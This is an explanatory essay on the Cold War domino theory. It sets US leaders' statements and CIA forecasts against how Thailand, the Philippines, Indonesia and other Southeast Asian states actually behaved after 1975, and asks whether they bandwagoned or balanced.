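# The Domino Theory and Cold War Fears of Bandwagoning: What the Evidence Shows

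## What was the domino theory?

The domino theory was the claim that if one country fell to communism, its neighbors or other allies of the United States would follow in turn. American leaders relied on it during the Cold War, most heavily to explain why the United States should fight in Vietnam. President Dwight D. Eisenhower introduced the image of falling dominoes in 1954, though the idea was older.

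Some believers in the domino theory pictured armies crossing borders. Others expected that frightened governments, after watching a communist victory, would make peace with the winners or join them. Whether that expectation is right affects when a great power should intervene, as the political scientist Randall Schweller (1994) explains in *Bandwagoning for Profit*. If states usually unite against a country that is expanding, aggression tends to be self-defeating, and a great power can leave distant places alone. Intervening there may even turn the local states against it. But if states tend to join whoever is winning, a great power has good reason to fight for places that are worth little to it in themselves.

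### The Cold War setting

The Soviet Union controlled much of East-Central Europe after the Second World War, and in 1949 Chinese communists won a civil war and took power in the world's most populous country. The United States responded with containment, a policy of tolerating communist rule where it already existed while trying to stop it from spreading. President Harry Truman committed the country to this policy in 1947, when he asked Congress for aid to Turkey and to Greece, whose government was fighting a communist insurgency.

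Containment rested on alliances. In Europe, the United States joined Canada and ten European countries in the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) in 1949. In Asia, it signed separate defense treaties with Japan, South Korea, the Philippines and the Nationalist Chinese government on Taiwan, and in 1954 it helped found the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO). The Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Lyndon Johnson and Richard Russell on 27 May 1964* (1964) describes SEATO as loosely modeled on NATO. One difference was that only two of SEATO's eight members, Thailand and the Philippines, were in Southeast Asia; the others were the United States, Britain, France, Australia, New Zealand and Pakistan. Leaders in Washington did not always know how many countries belonged. In the 1964 telephone call, Senator Richard Russell guessed that there were 12 or 14 members besides the United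 States, and President Lyndon Johnson settled on 14.

France had ruled Vietnam as part of Indochina, along with Laos and Cambodia. The communist leader Ho Chi Minh declared Vietnam's independence in 1945. His party led a nationalist movement, the Vietminh, which fought France until it captured the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in May 1954. A peace conference at Geneva then divided Vietnam at the seventeenth parallel, with a communist government in Hanoi to the north and an anticommunist one in Saigon to the south. The United States backed Saigon, at first with money and advisers and from 1965 with large numbers of combat troops. North Vietnam won the war in 1975.

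The debate over the domino theory relies on four terms. *Balancing* means arming or aligning with others against the stronger or more threatening side. *Bandwagoning* means aligning with the side that is stronger, more threatening or expected to win, though scholars disagree about exactly what counts. *Accommodation* means improving relations with a threatening power without joining it or accepting its direction, as when a government opens an embassy and signs a trade deal but keeps its own foreign policy. *Credibility* is the degree to which others believe that a state will carry out its promises and threats.

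### The belief in the leaders' own words

Dean Acheson, then the second-ranking official in the State Department, made the argument in February 1947 to persuade congressional leaders to help Greece. He recalled in his memoirs that he compared Greece to a rotten apple in a barrel. The rot would spread to Iran and everything east of it, to Africa through Asia Minor and Egypt, and to Europe through Italy and France, which had the strongest communist parties in Western Europe. Schweller quotes a similar warning Acheson gave the cabinet that year as an example of the bandwagoning image behind containment.

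In *The Domino Theory*, the historian Edwin Moïse finds Acheson's geography peculiar. Greece's only non-communist neighbor was Turkey, which already bordered the Soviet Union. A communist Greece therefore would not have exposed any new country to the kind of contagion in Acheson's barrel-of-apples analogy. The legislators still seem to have found his case persuasive.

China ought to have been a major test of the theory. In November 1948 Madame Chiang Kai-shek, the wife of China's president, told Americans that "if China falls, all of Asia goes." Several prominent Americans agreed, but top officials in Washington did not take up the argument. China fell the next year, and no string of countries followed. Moïse points out that officials in Washington came to believe only after this that the loss of Indochina, a far smaller place, would set off a cascade. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads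 of the American armed services, wrote in April 1950 that its loss would "undoubtedly lead to the fall of the other mainland states of Southeast Asia." John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, went further in March 1953, naming Japan, Indochina, India, Pakistan, Iran and NATO as the strong points around the communist bloc and warning that losing any one of them would set off a chain reaction in which the United States would lose the rest.

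The name dates from April 7, 1954, a month before France lost at Dien Bien Phu, when a reporter asked Eisenhower to explain why Indochina mattered to the free world. His answer, recorded in the American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference* (1954), began with tin, tungsten and rubber, and with the 450 million people in Asia who already lived under communist rule. He then described the "falling domino" principle. If you knock over the first domino in a row, he said, it is a "certainty" that the last will go over very quickly. But when he listed Indochina, Burma, Thailand, the Malay Peninsula and Indonesia a few sentences later, he spoke of a "possible sequence of events." He saw a further threat to the island chain of Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines, and then to Australia and New Zealand.

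Eisenhower had wavered in private as well. At a National Security Council meeting the day before, he objected to the idea that losing Indochina would necessarily mean losing the rest of Southeast Asia. A few minutes later, when his treasury secretary asked whether the United States had to oppose communism everywhere, he called Indochina the first in a row of dominoes and said its neighbors would shortly fall with it. He stayed calm after Dien Bien Phu fell, telling reporters on May 12 that he was working to keep the first domino from knocking down the others. Dulles had explained a day earlier that the theory assumed each country faced the threat alone, and that it would not necessarily hold if they formed an alliance. Such an alliance, SEATO, was formed in September.

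The idea then dropped out of sight for some years. Eisenhower revived it on January 19, 1961, his last full day in office, when he warned President-elect John F. Kennedy about Laos. He said that if Laos went communist, it would be "just a question of time" before its neighbors from Burma to South Vietnam did too. Later that year, after long deliberation, the State and Defense Departments sent Kennedy a joint memorandum, drafted and revised at a high level. They foresaw the "near certainty" that after the loss of South Vietnam the rest of Southeast Asia, along with Indonesia, would come to "a complete accommodation with Communism, if not formal incorporation within the Communist bloc." Officials had made equally strong statements under Eisenhower, but Moïse notes that these usually came from one person speaking without a prepared text.

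Kennedy endorsed the theory in a television interview on September 9, 1963. When David Brinkley of NBC asked whether he had any reason to doubt it, Kennedy replied, "No, I believe it," according to the American Presidency Project's transcript. He said the loss of South Vietnam would give China, looming just beyond the frontier, a better position for a guerrilla assault on Malaya, and would make China and the communists look like "the wave of the future" in the region.

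In 1961 Johnson told Kennedy that if the United States gave up on Vietnam and Thailand, its next line of defense would be San Francisco. As president, he varied how far back the retreat would go. In the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 March 1964* (1964), he traced a withdrawal through Thailand and the Philippines to Honolulu. In a February 1965 White House recording, while deciding how far to escalate, he said that if the communists took South Vietnam, they would take Thailand, Indonesia and Burma and come back to the Philippines.

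Eisenhower was still pressing the case that month. He spent the morning of February 17 with Johnson in the Cabinet Room and, according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Meeting with the President* (1965), began by defining the American purpose as denying Southeast Asia to the communists. That evening Johnson gave the Senate Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, a long report on Eisenhower's views, according to the LBJ Presidential Library's *Telephone conversation # 6854* (1965). Most of the public already agreed. In a Harris poll that February, 78 percent of respondents expected an American withdrawal to end with communists in control of all of Southeast Asia, while 10 percent disagreed.

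### Five ways for a domino to fall

Unlike dominoes, countries fall for different reasons. In their statements, the leaders conflated at least five processes, each of which involves different people and would leave different evidence.

Force is the simplest way communism could spread from one country to the next. A newly communist state might invade its neighbor, or send guerrillas, weapons and instructors across the border. Kennedy described this kind of threat in his remark about Malaya, as did Eisenhower when he warned in August 1953 that without Indochina the Malay Peninsula would be "scarcely defensible" and India outflanked. If communism spreads by force, countries that border a communist state should fall before those farther away, and each case should involve foreign soldiers or supply lines.

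Nearness did matter historically. Of the countries that were communist during the Vietnam War, Moïse counts only the Soviet Union and Cuba as having become communist without bordering communist territory. But the communist victory in China had not brought down Burma, which makes it hard to explain why the loss of Indochina would. Burma had a long and almost undefended border with China, crossed by roads from the Second World War, and the two governments disputed a large area along it. Anticommunist forces were raiding China from the Burmese side, which would have given Beijing a pretext for an attack. Yet the Burmese government did not seem about to fall in 1954. Eisenhower still expected Burma to fall if Indochina did, although Indochina had about 8 percent of China's land area and 5 percent of its population, barely touched Burma, and had no military road leading into it.

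A communist victory could also spread communism by example, without a foreign army. It would encourage revolutionaries elsewhere and make it easier for them to find recruits, while soldiers and officials on the government's side would start to wonder whether they could win. Distance would then matter less than the strength of the local communist party, which is how Acheson could link Greece to France and Italy. This effect would be most likely in countries that already had an insurgency or a large communist party. In the late 1940s communists were fighting guerrilla campaigns in Malaya and the Philippines, and they staged a brief rebellion in Indonesia in 1948.

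Eisenhower's concern about Japan was economic. He argued at the 1954 press conference that Japan needed Southeast Asia as a trading area and that without it, Japan would have only one place to go, "toward the Communist areas in order to live." Presumably, Japan would lose markets and raw materials, trade more with China and the Soviet Union to replace them, and then make political concessions to protect that trade. This would happen slowly and would show in trade figures well before it showed in any treaty. The argument holds only if communist governments in Southeast Asia would refuse to deal with a non-communist Japan and Japan could not find enough customers elsewhere, but Eisenhower stated neither assumption.

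The theory also predicted a loss of faith in American protection. Governments that depended on the United States would see it abandon an ally, conclude that it would abandon them too, and settle with the other side while they could still get decent terms. Some authors call this the "psychological domino theory" and associate it with the 1960s, but Moïse finds a large psychological element from the late 1940s on. The 1961 memorandum fits the pattern, since a region can reach an accommodation without being invaded. Richard Nixon, then out of office, put the idea starkly in January 1965. If the people of Southeast Asia decided that communism was the wave of the future, he said, "they are going to go Communist before the wave engulfs them." In a July call that appears in the Miller Center's *I Don't Want to Be a Warmonger* (1965), Johnson told the civil rights leader Martin Luther King Jr. that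 a pullout would make American commitments worthless everywhere and that trouble in Thailand and the Philippines would follow.

If countries fall because they lose faith in American promises, those that depend most on the promises should fall first, wherever they are. The Philippines, an ally across the sea, might fall before Burma, which had no American treaty to rely on. The evidence would be diplomatic, with governments renouncing their treaties with Washington, closing American bases and signing pacts with Moscow or Beijing. The argument also assumes that other governments would take America's conduct in Vietnam as a sign of how it would treat them. Moïse describes the underlying presumption as a belief that neither friends nor enemies could understand an American policy of defending some areas and not others.

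Senator Russell doubted the argument at the time. *A Confirmed Cold Warrior?* (James Schneider, 2002), a study of Johnson's telephone tapes, recounts how Johnson made it to him in the call of May 27, 1964. Russell granted that Vietnam mattered psychologically. But when Johnson brought up treaty commitments and the country's reputation for keeping them, Russell replied that no other signatory was observing the SEATO treaty, so he doubted that anyone would blame the United States for not observing it.

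The last fear was that, after winning in one place, a rival might think less of American resolve and attack somewhere else. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Johnson in 1965 that if the communist world learned that Washington would not see its commitments through, he did not know where they would "stay their hand." Vancouver Island University's *Johnson Recalls His Decision to Commit Troops (1965)* includes this passage from Johnson's memoirs. In a 1964 call that the history site Not Even Past discusses, Johnson told his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, that the communists "may just chase you right into your own kitchen." He told Dirksen that since the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, everyone had known that dictators feed on concessions. If this fear was right, new attacks or demands should follow, and they could come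 in Berlin or Korea as easily as in Thailand. Allies might well respond by seeking closer ties with the United States.

Of these five processes, only the loss of faith ends in bandwagoning as Stephen Walt uses the word. Walt, the political scientist behind balance-of-threat theory, which holds that states align against the most threatening power, applies the term only to voluntary shifts toward the winner. A government does not choose a side when an invading army replaces it or guerrillas overthrow it, even if some of the guerrillas joined because they wanted to be with the winners. An emboldened Soviet Union is attacking rather than realigning. Japan is a closer case. Trading with China and softening its tone would be accommodation, and Japan would be bandwagoning only if it took the communist side against the United States. To judge whether a communist takeover next door to Vietnam is evidence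 of bandwagoning, one therefore has to know how it happened.

The remedies also differ. The United States could help Thailand guard its borders against infiltration, and it could buy more Japanese goods to ease Japan's predicament. Only the two fears about American resolve, that allies would doubt it and that the rival would grow bolder, give a reason to fight for a place that has no value of its own, and the same reason applies to every such place.

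### A chain or a single shock

The metaphor also carries a claim about probability, which a small calculation makes plain. Take five countries in a row behind a Vietnam that has already fallen. Suppose that each of them falls with probability 0.8 once the one before it has fallen, and is safe otherwise. (The figure is invented for the example; no one measured it.) All five fall only if every link gives way:

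0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

Even with strong links, the last country is about twice as likely to stand as to fall. The chance that no country falls is 0.20, and the chance that exactly one falls is 0.16. On average, 2.7 of the five fall. For the last country to be 90 percent likely to fall, each link would need a probability of about 0.98, so Eisenhower's "certainty" about the last domino requires every link to be nearly certain.

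The calculation gives every link the same probability, but the probabilities might change along the row. If each fall made the next more likely, so that the probabilities rose from 0.80 through 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 to 0.99, the chance of losing all five would be about 0.58. If governments farther down the row used the time to arm themselves or win over discontented peasants, the probabilities would decrease from one link to the next.

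The loss of Vietnam could instead affect all five countries at once, with each falling with probability 0.8 whatever happens to the others. The chance that all five fall is still 0.33, but the average number of losses rises from 2.7 to 4. The fifth country's chance of falling rises from one in three at the end of the chain to four in five, and the probability that no country falls drops from 0.20 to about 0.0003. Independence is also an assumption. If all five governments responded to the same news in exactly the same way, there would be a 0.8 probability that all of them fell and a 0.2 probability that none did.

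| | Chain of links | One shock, separate reactions | One shock, identical reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five fall | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| None falls | 0.20 | 0.0003 | 0.20 |
| Fifth country falls | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average number of falls | 2.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

If countries fall in a chain, each one endangering the next, a defender can choose a link and reinforce it. Reducing the third country's chance of falling from 0.8 to 0.4 also halves the chance of losing the fourth and the fifth. But if one shock hits them all at once, holding Thailand does not protect Indonesia. Armed conquest overland looks like a chain, because an army has to get through one country to reach the next. Lost faith in American protection looks more like a shock, because news from Saigon reaches Bangkok and Manila on the same day. When CIA analysts assessed the question in June 1964, they expected the effect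 to be simultaneous rather than to spread from country to country.

American officials sometimes described a chain of losses that the United States could interrupt, and sometimes a nearly automatic collapse. Eisenhower said in 1953 that the United States could still stop the process after Indochina fell, though it would be harder. A decade later William Bundy, the assistant secretary of state for the Far East, asked the Joint Chiefs whether another defensive line might save the remaining countries. They answered that there was no fall-back position in Southeast Asia and that Thailand would go "almost automatically." They thought that after a defeat in South Vietnam, the other governments might not even let the United States try to defend them.

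### A prediction without a date

Domino theorists seldom made clear what would count as evidence against their forecast. They did not agree on how far the effects would reach. Modest versions stopped at Thailand, and the usual one ran as far as Indonesia. Walt Rostow, who had been Johnson's national security adviser, said in 1969 that a pullout from Vietnam would mean pulling out of all of Asia. There was also no deadline. Eisenhower's phrase was "just a question of time," and Johnson wrote in his memoirs that he had expected Southeast Asia to pass under communist control "slowly or quickly, but inevitably." With wording like that, a country that is still non-communist after ten years does not refute the forecast, because it could still fall later.

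It was also unclear what "falling" meant. The 1961 memorandum covered everything from "complete accommodation" to formal membership of the communist bloc, though a government that trades with Beijing is in a very different position from one that takes Beijing's orders. Moïse finds that officials occasionally named the Soviets as the ones who would take over, more often the Chinese, and most often just "communists," without giving a nationality. They did not acknowledge that a victory by a country's own communists might have different consequences from conquest by a larger communist power.

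The American response also gave believers a way to defend the theory whatever happened. Dulles said in 1954 that an alliance could suspend the theory. If the dominoes then stood, a believer could credit the alliance, and if they fell, he could say it had been too weak. Crediting the alliance can be an honest argument, since people may act on a correct warning and so prevent what it predicted. But anyone who makes that argument has to show that the action prevented the outcome.

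Nixon's version of the theory became weaker and harder to test over time. In 1965 he said that if Vietnam was lost, all of Southeast Asia was lost. In another statement that year, he came closer than most to making a testable forecast. If South Vietnam fell, even through a political settlement, he had "no doubt" that Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Indonesia would fall too, and that within three or four years the United States would have to save the Philippines. For Japan, the last country on his list, he gave no date beyond "eventually." By 1970, when he was president and the theory was openly ridiculed, he said only that defeat in Vietnam would be "immensely discouraging" to the non-communist countries of Asia and "ominously encouraging" to China and the Soviet Union, a claim that hardly any event could disprove.

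## What happened in Southeast Asia after 1975?

Communists took power in Cambodia, South Vietnam and Laos in 1975, and nowhere else in Southeast Asia after that. American intelligence analysts had made more testable forecasts than politicians had. In papers written between 1954 and 1968, the analysts predicted how a communist victory in Vietnam would affect its neighbors, often country by country.

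### Forecasts from inside the government

In June 1954, during the Geneva conference, American intelligence agencies estimated how Laos and Cambodia would fare through the end of the year under different settlements. The State Department's *Memorandum by Fisher Howe, Acting Special Assistant for Intelligence* (1954) summarizes their conclusions. If a settlement allowed the communists to dominate Vietnam eventually but not at once, the Laotian and Cambodian governments could probably keep control for some time. They would be in more danger if French troops and regular Vietminh units withdrew but Vietminh irregulars stayed, because local forces probably could not resist the irregulars for long without more outside support. A multinational guarantee would probably be enough if it came with military aid, protective forces in the area and a promise of help against subversion as well as invasion.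 If the conference partitioned Laos and Cambodia, probably only military occupation would keep them out of communist hands.

In this estimate, the analysts saw the danger as armed men already inside Laos and Cambodia. They did not think a French defeat would lead people there to side with the communists.

Ten years later the National Security Council wrote the domino theory into formal policy. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, drafted the passage on March 16, 1964, and the council adopted it the next day. Harold Ford quotes the forecast in *Thoughts Engendered by Robert McNamara's In Retrospect*. McNamara predicted that unless South Vietnam became an independent non-communist state, Laos and Cambodia would probably fall under communist dominance, Burma would accommodate to communism, and Indonesia, which he expected to turn communist, would take over Malaysia. Thailand might hold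 for a time with American help, though the text in *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam* has "without help," which implies that Thailand might hold for a time on its own. Even the Philippines would become shaky, and the threat to countries from India to Japan would grow.

The White House adopted this policy before asking the CIA whether the domino theory was true. Johnson asked whether the rest of Southeast Asia would "necessarily fall" if North Vietnam gained control of Laos and South Vietnam, according to HISTORY.com's *CIA report challenges "domino theory"* (2009). The Board of National Estimates, a panel of senior analysts under Sherman Kent, replied on June 9 in a short memorandum, the CIA's *Would the Loss of South Vietnam and Laos Precipitate a "Domino Effect"* (1964).

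The Board first defined the "domino effect," then considered whether to expect one. The phrase seemed to mean that one nation's fall to communism weakens other countries' resistance and makes their fall easier or even causes it. The Board presumed that people who believed in the effect did not necessarily expect neighboring countries to collapse quickly, one after another, as the image literally implied. The most specific version of the claim was that the loss of South Vietnam and Laos would lead "almost inevitably" to communist rule in other states of the area, and perhaps beyond it.

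The Board rejected that claim. It expected every Far Eastern country to feel the effect directly and at the same time, but it thought that none would quickly succumb, with the possible exception of Cambodia. Cambodia's ruler, Prince Norodom Sihanouk, already considered a communist victory inevitable and was moving toward accommodation, so he would probably move faster. Elsewhere, the Board thought any further spread would take time, during which the situation might change in ways that hurt the communists. It also argued that the United States could probably still deter China and North Vietnam from open attack as long as it could operate from the islands between the Philippines and Japan, on which its military strength in the region rested.

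But the Board also warned in the CIA memorandum that the loss would be "profoundly damaging" to the American position in the Far East, chiefly because Washington had promised so persistently and publicly to prevent it. The Board expected that American prestige and credibility would suffer, enemies would be encouraged, and other states would be more inclined to accommodate the communists. China would gain prestige, and its argument that local revolutionaries could win without provoking a major war would look stronger. How far each country moved away from the United States would depend a good deal on what Washington did next.

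The Board forecast that Thailand would almost certainly shift toward neutralism and cooperate less with the United States. It expected little change in Burma, which had already cut most of its American ties. Malaysia's leaders and their British and Australian backers would want a clear American commitment against Indonesia, which would campaign more boldly to crush the new Malaysian federation. Filipino nationalists would demand restrictions on American bases, but their government's policy would not change, at least under the administration then in office. Taiwan would be disheartened but would not seek terms, and Japan would make a few concessions over bases while keeping its main policies. These forecasts assumed a clear-cut communist victory, with American forces gone from Indochina. A slower and more ambiguous victory would probably have had similar but milder effects.

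The CIA returned to the subject in September 1967, when its director, Richard Helms, sent Johnson a 33-page paper called "Implications of an Unfavorable Outcome in Vietnam." A senior estimator had written it after consulting more than 30 colleagues. He assumed that the United States would make concessions in a negotiated settlement and that the communists would then take over, perhaps within a year. According to the historian Mark Lawrence's *The Consequences of Defeat in Vietnam* (2011), the estimator forecast that Laos and Cambodia would become communist. He thought that Malaya, Burma, the Philippines and Indonesia would probably stay under anticommunist control if the United States offered fresh reassurance, and that Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would remain American allies.

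The paper's best-known line is that the risks were "probably more limited and controllable than most previous argument has indicated." The State Department's *Editorial Note* puts more weight on the harms the paper also described, including lasting damage to the American position abroad and instability in other parts of Southeast Asia. According to Ford, the estimator thought the worst damage might be self-inflicted, because Americans could quarrel so bitterly over the defeat that other countries would lose confidence in American leadership.

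Lawrence calls this the only detailed official study of what defeat would mean between the escalation of 1965 and the end of Johnson's presidency. But the intelligence agencies finished another in November 1968, two months before Johnson left office. The CIA's *Southeast Asia After Vietnam* (1968) considered a settlement that let the communists take over South Vietnam within a year or two. The analysts did not expect local revolutionaries to make rapid gains elsewhere, because most countries had too few of them. The Malayan communists had fewer than 1,000 men, hiding just north of the Thai border. The Philippine guerrillas had an armed core of about 150 and had become something like a mafia. A few hundred Indonesian communists had retreated to the hills of Java. Thailand had about 1,500 insurgents in its northeast and several hundred more in the north. Burma's communists were the exception,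 with about 4,000 fighters, but they needed the help of ethnic rebels who mostly distrusted them.

The analysts thought the greater danger was that governments would become defeatist and cut their ties with Washington to placate Hanoi and Beijing. They did not rule this out, but thought leaders would probably wait to see how the communists and the Americans behaved. Army and Air Force intelligence dissented. They expected Laos and Cambodia to come under communist domination fairly soon, and governments on the mainland to seek some accommodation in the longer term, whatever assurances Washington gave. A Navy dissenter thought that Thailand in particular would begin adjusting to the new situation after a communist takeover.

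### What policymakers did with the papers

The June 1964 memorandum reached senior officials. A note attached to the CIA file shows that William Bundy had it included in the papers for a June 15 meeting in Secretary Rusk's conference room. It had no visible effect, and even the CIA's director, John McCone, did not accept it. When General Earle Wheeler told Johnson that September that the Joint Chiefs unanimously believed losing South Vietnam meant losing all of Southeast Asia, McCone and Rusk agreed forcefully.

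McNamara wrote in his 1995 memoir that the Board had confirmed the domino theory. Ford shows that McNamara quoted the passages about damage but omitted the Board's statement that no country, except possibly Cambodia, would quickly fall. Ford is not a neutral source. He explains in *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* that he was a senior member of the staff that produced these estimates, and he calls his own involvement a hazard to scholarship. But he is right about the omission, which anyone can check against the memorandum.

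Johnson kept the 1967 paper so secret that McNamara first saw it while writing his memoir. Helms had sent it in a sealed envelope with a note assuring the president that the CIA was not defeatist and that no other official would receive it. Lawrence found no clear record of what Johnson thought of it. Not Even Past's *Changing Course Vietnam or Not* suggests that he may have been reluctant to consider winding down a war in which he had invested so much.

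### Laos, Cambodia and the war in Indochina

Cambodia fell before South Vietnam. Its communists, the Khmer Rouge, entered Phnom Penh on April 17, 1975, and North Vietnamese troops took Saigon on April 30. General Lon Nol had overthrown Sihanouk in March 1970 and taken Cambodia into the war on the American side. The North Vietnamese did much of the early fighting against his army, but by 1973 the Khmer Rouge were doing most of it. In August of that year Congress ended the American bombing that had helped keep Lon Nol in power.

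In Laos, a 1973 ceasefire led to a coalition government in which the communist Pathet Lao shared power with its opponents. After Phnom Penh and Saigon fell, leading anticommunist ministers and generals fled, and the Pathet Lao moved into the towns with little fighting. It abolished the monarchy in December 1975 and signed a friendship treaty with Vietnam in 1977.

Cambodia took the opposite course from Laos. The Khmer Rouge regarded Vietnam as an enemy and by 1977 were raiding across its border, with Chinese support. The domino forecasts did not include the possibility that a new communist state would go to war with its communist neighbor.

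### The countries that stayed non-communist

The five remaining countries other than Thailand kept the same regimes between 1975 and 1980. Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines, Suharto in Indonesia, Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore and Ne Win in Burma were all still in power. Malaysia had a new prime minister, but only because the old one died in office.

**The Philippines** came closest to what the loss-of-faith version of the theory predicted. After Saigon fell, Marcos talked of reconsidering the American bases, recognized Beijing in June 1975 and opened relations with Hanoi a year later. But he used the base talks to improve his terms. Under an agreement of January 1979, the United States acknowledged Philippine sovereignty over Clark Air Base and the naval base at Subic Bay, promised more aid and kept the use of both bases. The mutual defense treaty stayed in force. A communist insurgency grew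 in the later 1970s, but it did so under Marcos's martial law and after China had lost interest in supplying it.

**Malaysia** recognized Beijing in May 1974, eleven months before Saigon fell, so the final collapse cannot explain that decision. It had been promoting a neutral Southeast Asia since 1971, but that year it also joined a defense arrangement with Britain, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore, and it remained a member. Communist guerrillas carried out a burst of attacks in the mid-1970s but did not come close to taking power.

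**Singapore** had good reason to look for a new protector, because Britain was withdrawing the forces that had guarded the island. It traded with China, and Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew visited Beijing in 1976, but he waited for Indonesia to restore diplomatic relations with China before establishing Singapore's in 1990.

**Indonesia** had destroyed its large communist party through mass killings in 1965 and 1966. It froze relations with Beijing in 1967 and did not restore them until 1990. It had an embassy in Hanoi throughout, but there is no sign that this meant deference to Vietnam. In December 1975, seven months after Saigon fell, Suharto invaded East Timor, a Portuguese colony about to become independent, in part because, he claimed, he feared a left-wing state there. His government was plainly not frightened into accommodating the left.

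**Burma** had no alliance or foreign bases to give up. It had restored normal relations with China after a violent quarrel in 1967, even though China was still arming Burmese communists. In 1979 Ne Win took Burma out of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states outside the two Cold War blocs, to protest what his government saw as its drift toward Moscow under Cuban leadership.

Elsewhere in the region, governments did dismantle one American-sponsored institution, SEATO. Thailand and the Philippines called for its end in July 1975, and it closed in June 1977. Its members left the underlying defense treaty in force, so Thailand could still invoke it when it next felt threatened.

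### ASEAN and the wars between communist states

Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 1967. Their heads of government first met as a group in Bali, Indonesia, in February 1976, ten months after the communist victories. They signed a treaty, open to other Southeast Asian states, promising to respect one another's sovereignty and settle disputes peacefully. They also agreed to cooperate more closely in politics and economics, but they did not form a military alliance. Any security cooperation remained between pairs of members and outside the ASEAN framework.

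The Bali summit is therefore weak evidence for balancing. The five governments drew together in response to communist victories, which is consistent with balancing, but they also gave Hanoi the option of joining them. They were hedging, and Vietnam's behavior would determine whether their closer ties or their offer to Hanoi mattered.

Vietnam at first treated ASEAN as an American front, but changed its approach as its quarrel with Cambodia and China worsened. In September and October 1978, Prime Minister Pham Van Dong toured the capitals of all five ASEAN members, offering friendship treaties and promising not to support local insurgents. By then Vietnam had one of the largest armies in the world and had recently defeated the United States. None of the five governments signed, though the offer was an excellent opportunity for any that wanted to side with the winner.

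Vietnam signed a treaty with the Soviet Union in November 1978 and invaded Cambodia in late December. It captured Phnom Penh on January 7, 1979, and installed a friendly government. China, the Khmer Rouge's patron, attacked northern Vietnam on February 17 to punish it. Chinese troops took several provincial towns, suffered heavy losses, and withdrew in mid-March, while the Vietnamese stayed in Cambodia. Analysts had come close to foreseeing this quarrel in 1968. They thought Hanoi would probably use its victory to assert its independence from Beijing, with Soviet help, and that old distrust might then produce "serious strains," in the words of the CIA estimate.

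The ASEAN foreign ministers met within a week of Vietnam's capture of Phnom Penh and called for the withdrawal of foreign troops. At the United Nations that autumn, they led a campaign to deny Cambodia's seat to Vietnam's client government. As a result, the murderous Khmer Rouge government kept the seat. In November the General Assembly voted 91 to 21, with 29 abstentions, for an ASEAN resolution calling on foreign forces to leave.

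ASEAN's members disagreed about how to deal with Vietnam. Indonesia and Malaysia considered China the greater long-term danger and did not want to weaken Vietnam, which might help contain China. At a meeting in Kuantan in March 1980, their leaders suggested recognizing Vietnam's security interests in Cambodia if Hanoi would reduce its dependence on Moscow. Thailand and Singapore wanted more pressure on Vietnam. The Kuantan proposal lost whatever chance it had in June, when Vietnamese troops crossed into Thailand during fighting near the border. Even at their most conciliatory, Indonesia and Malaysia were trying to bargain with Vietnam, and both continued to vote against it.

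### Did Thailand join the winners?

Thailand is the best case for the domino theory outside Indochina. It had let the United States bomb Vietnam and Laos from its bases, faced a communist insurgency, and was separated from Vietnam only by Laos and Cambodia. In a little over a year, Thailand announced that American forces must leave, recognized Beijing, and opened relations with Hanoi.

Thai Prime Minister Kukrit Pramoj told parliament on March 19, 1975, that foreign troops would leave within a year, "to create balance in relationships with superpowers" (Khaosod English, *Saigon's Fall at 50*, 2025). The United States then had 25,000 troops and 350 aircraft in Thailand. South Vietnam's army was already retreating, but Saigon did not fall until six weeks later. By "balance," Kukrit meant an even-handed policy toward all the superpowers, which is different from what scholars mean by balancing.

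On July 1 Kukrit and Premier Zhou Enlai signed the communiqué that established relations between Thailand and China. China had been backing the Communist Party of Thailand's insurgency. The day before the signing, Mao Zedong told Kukrit not to worry about the party because it was too small, according to the Bangkok Post's *China, Thailand friends, Mao says Thai communists are nothing to fear*.

Some observers at the time thought Thailand was yielding to the communist victors. *The Press*, a New Zealand newspaper, wrote in *Winds of change in Thailand* (1975) that the "pliant Thais" were preparing to accommodate themselves to events in Indochina. The China specialist Oskar Weggel expressed the same idea in the title of *Thailand verneigt sich vor China* (1975) ("Thailand bows to China").

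The timing complicates this reading. Thai diplomats had begun looking for a more flexible policy in the late 1960s, when Washington first signaled that it wanted to do less in Asia. Richard Nixon went to Beijing in 1972, so when Kukrit recognized China three years later, he was following his American ally rather than deserting it. In October 1973 protesters drove out the military rulers who had brought the Americans in. Thanat Khoman, the former foreign minister who had arranged the American buildup, was already arguing in 1974 that the United States would never use the bases to defend Thailand, as The Press reported. Then in May 1975 Washington used the base at U-Tapao, against the Thai government's wishes, to recover the *Mayaguez*, an American ship the Khmer Rouge had seized. Many Thais took this as proof that they did not control their own territory.

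Thailand also kept much of its alliance with the United States. After talks on a smaller American presence broke down in the spring of 1976, the Thai government ordered the remaining troops out by July. About 250 American advisers stayed under a military aid agreement, according to The Press' *U.S. quits Thailand* (1976), and the Thai armed forces took over American radio and communications equipment. The 1954 defense treaty remained in force. Thailand opened relations with Hanoi in August 1976, but it did not take direction from Vietnam or grant it military rights.

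Thai politics then moved sharply to the right. A military coup in October 1976 ended three years of democratic rule, and the new prime minister, Thanin Kraivichien, was so anticommunist that relations with both Beijing and Hanoi cooled. A review article, *Political Change in Thailand, 1973-1976* (1980), discusses a study by William Bradley and three colleagues called *Thailand, Domino by Default?*, so scholars were still considering after the coup whether Thailand was a domino. The insurgency grew in these years, to more than 10,000 fighters by most estimates. But many of its recruits were students who had fled to the jungle after right-wing mobs and police killed protesters in Bangkok on the day of the coup. Repression drove these students to rebel, and the communist victory in Saigon adds little to the explanation. The generals removed Thanin a year later and repaired relations with both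 governments.

Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia ended this even-handedness. Vietnamese troops were now on the Thai border, and Thailand chose to oppose them. It let China send weapons across Thai territory to the Khmer Rouge and sought more American arms. President Jimmy Carter confirmed that the 1954 treaty still applied. China in turn dropped its support for the Thai communists, and their radio station in southern China went off the air in July 1979. The insurgency collapsed in the early 1980s.

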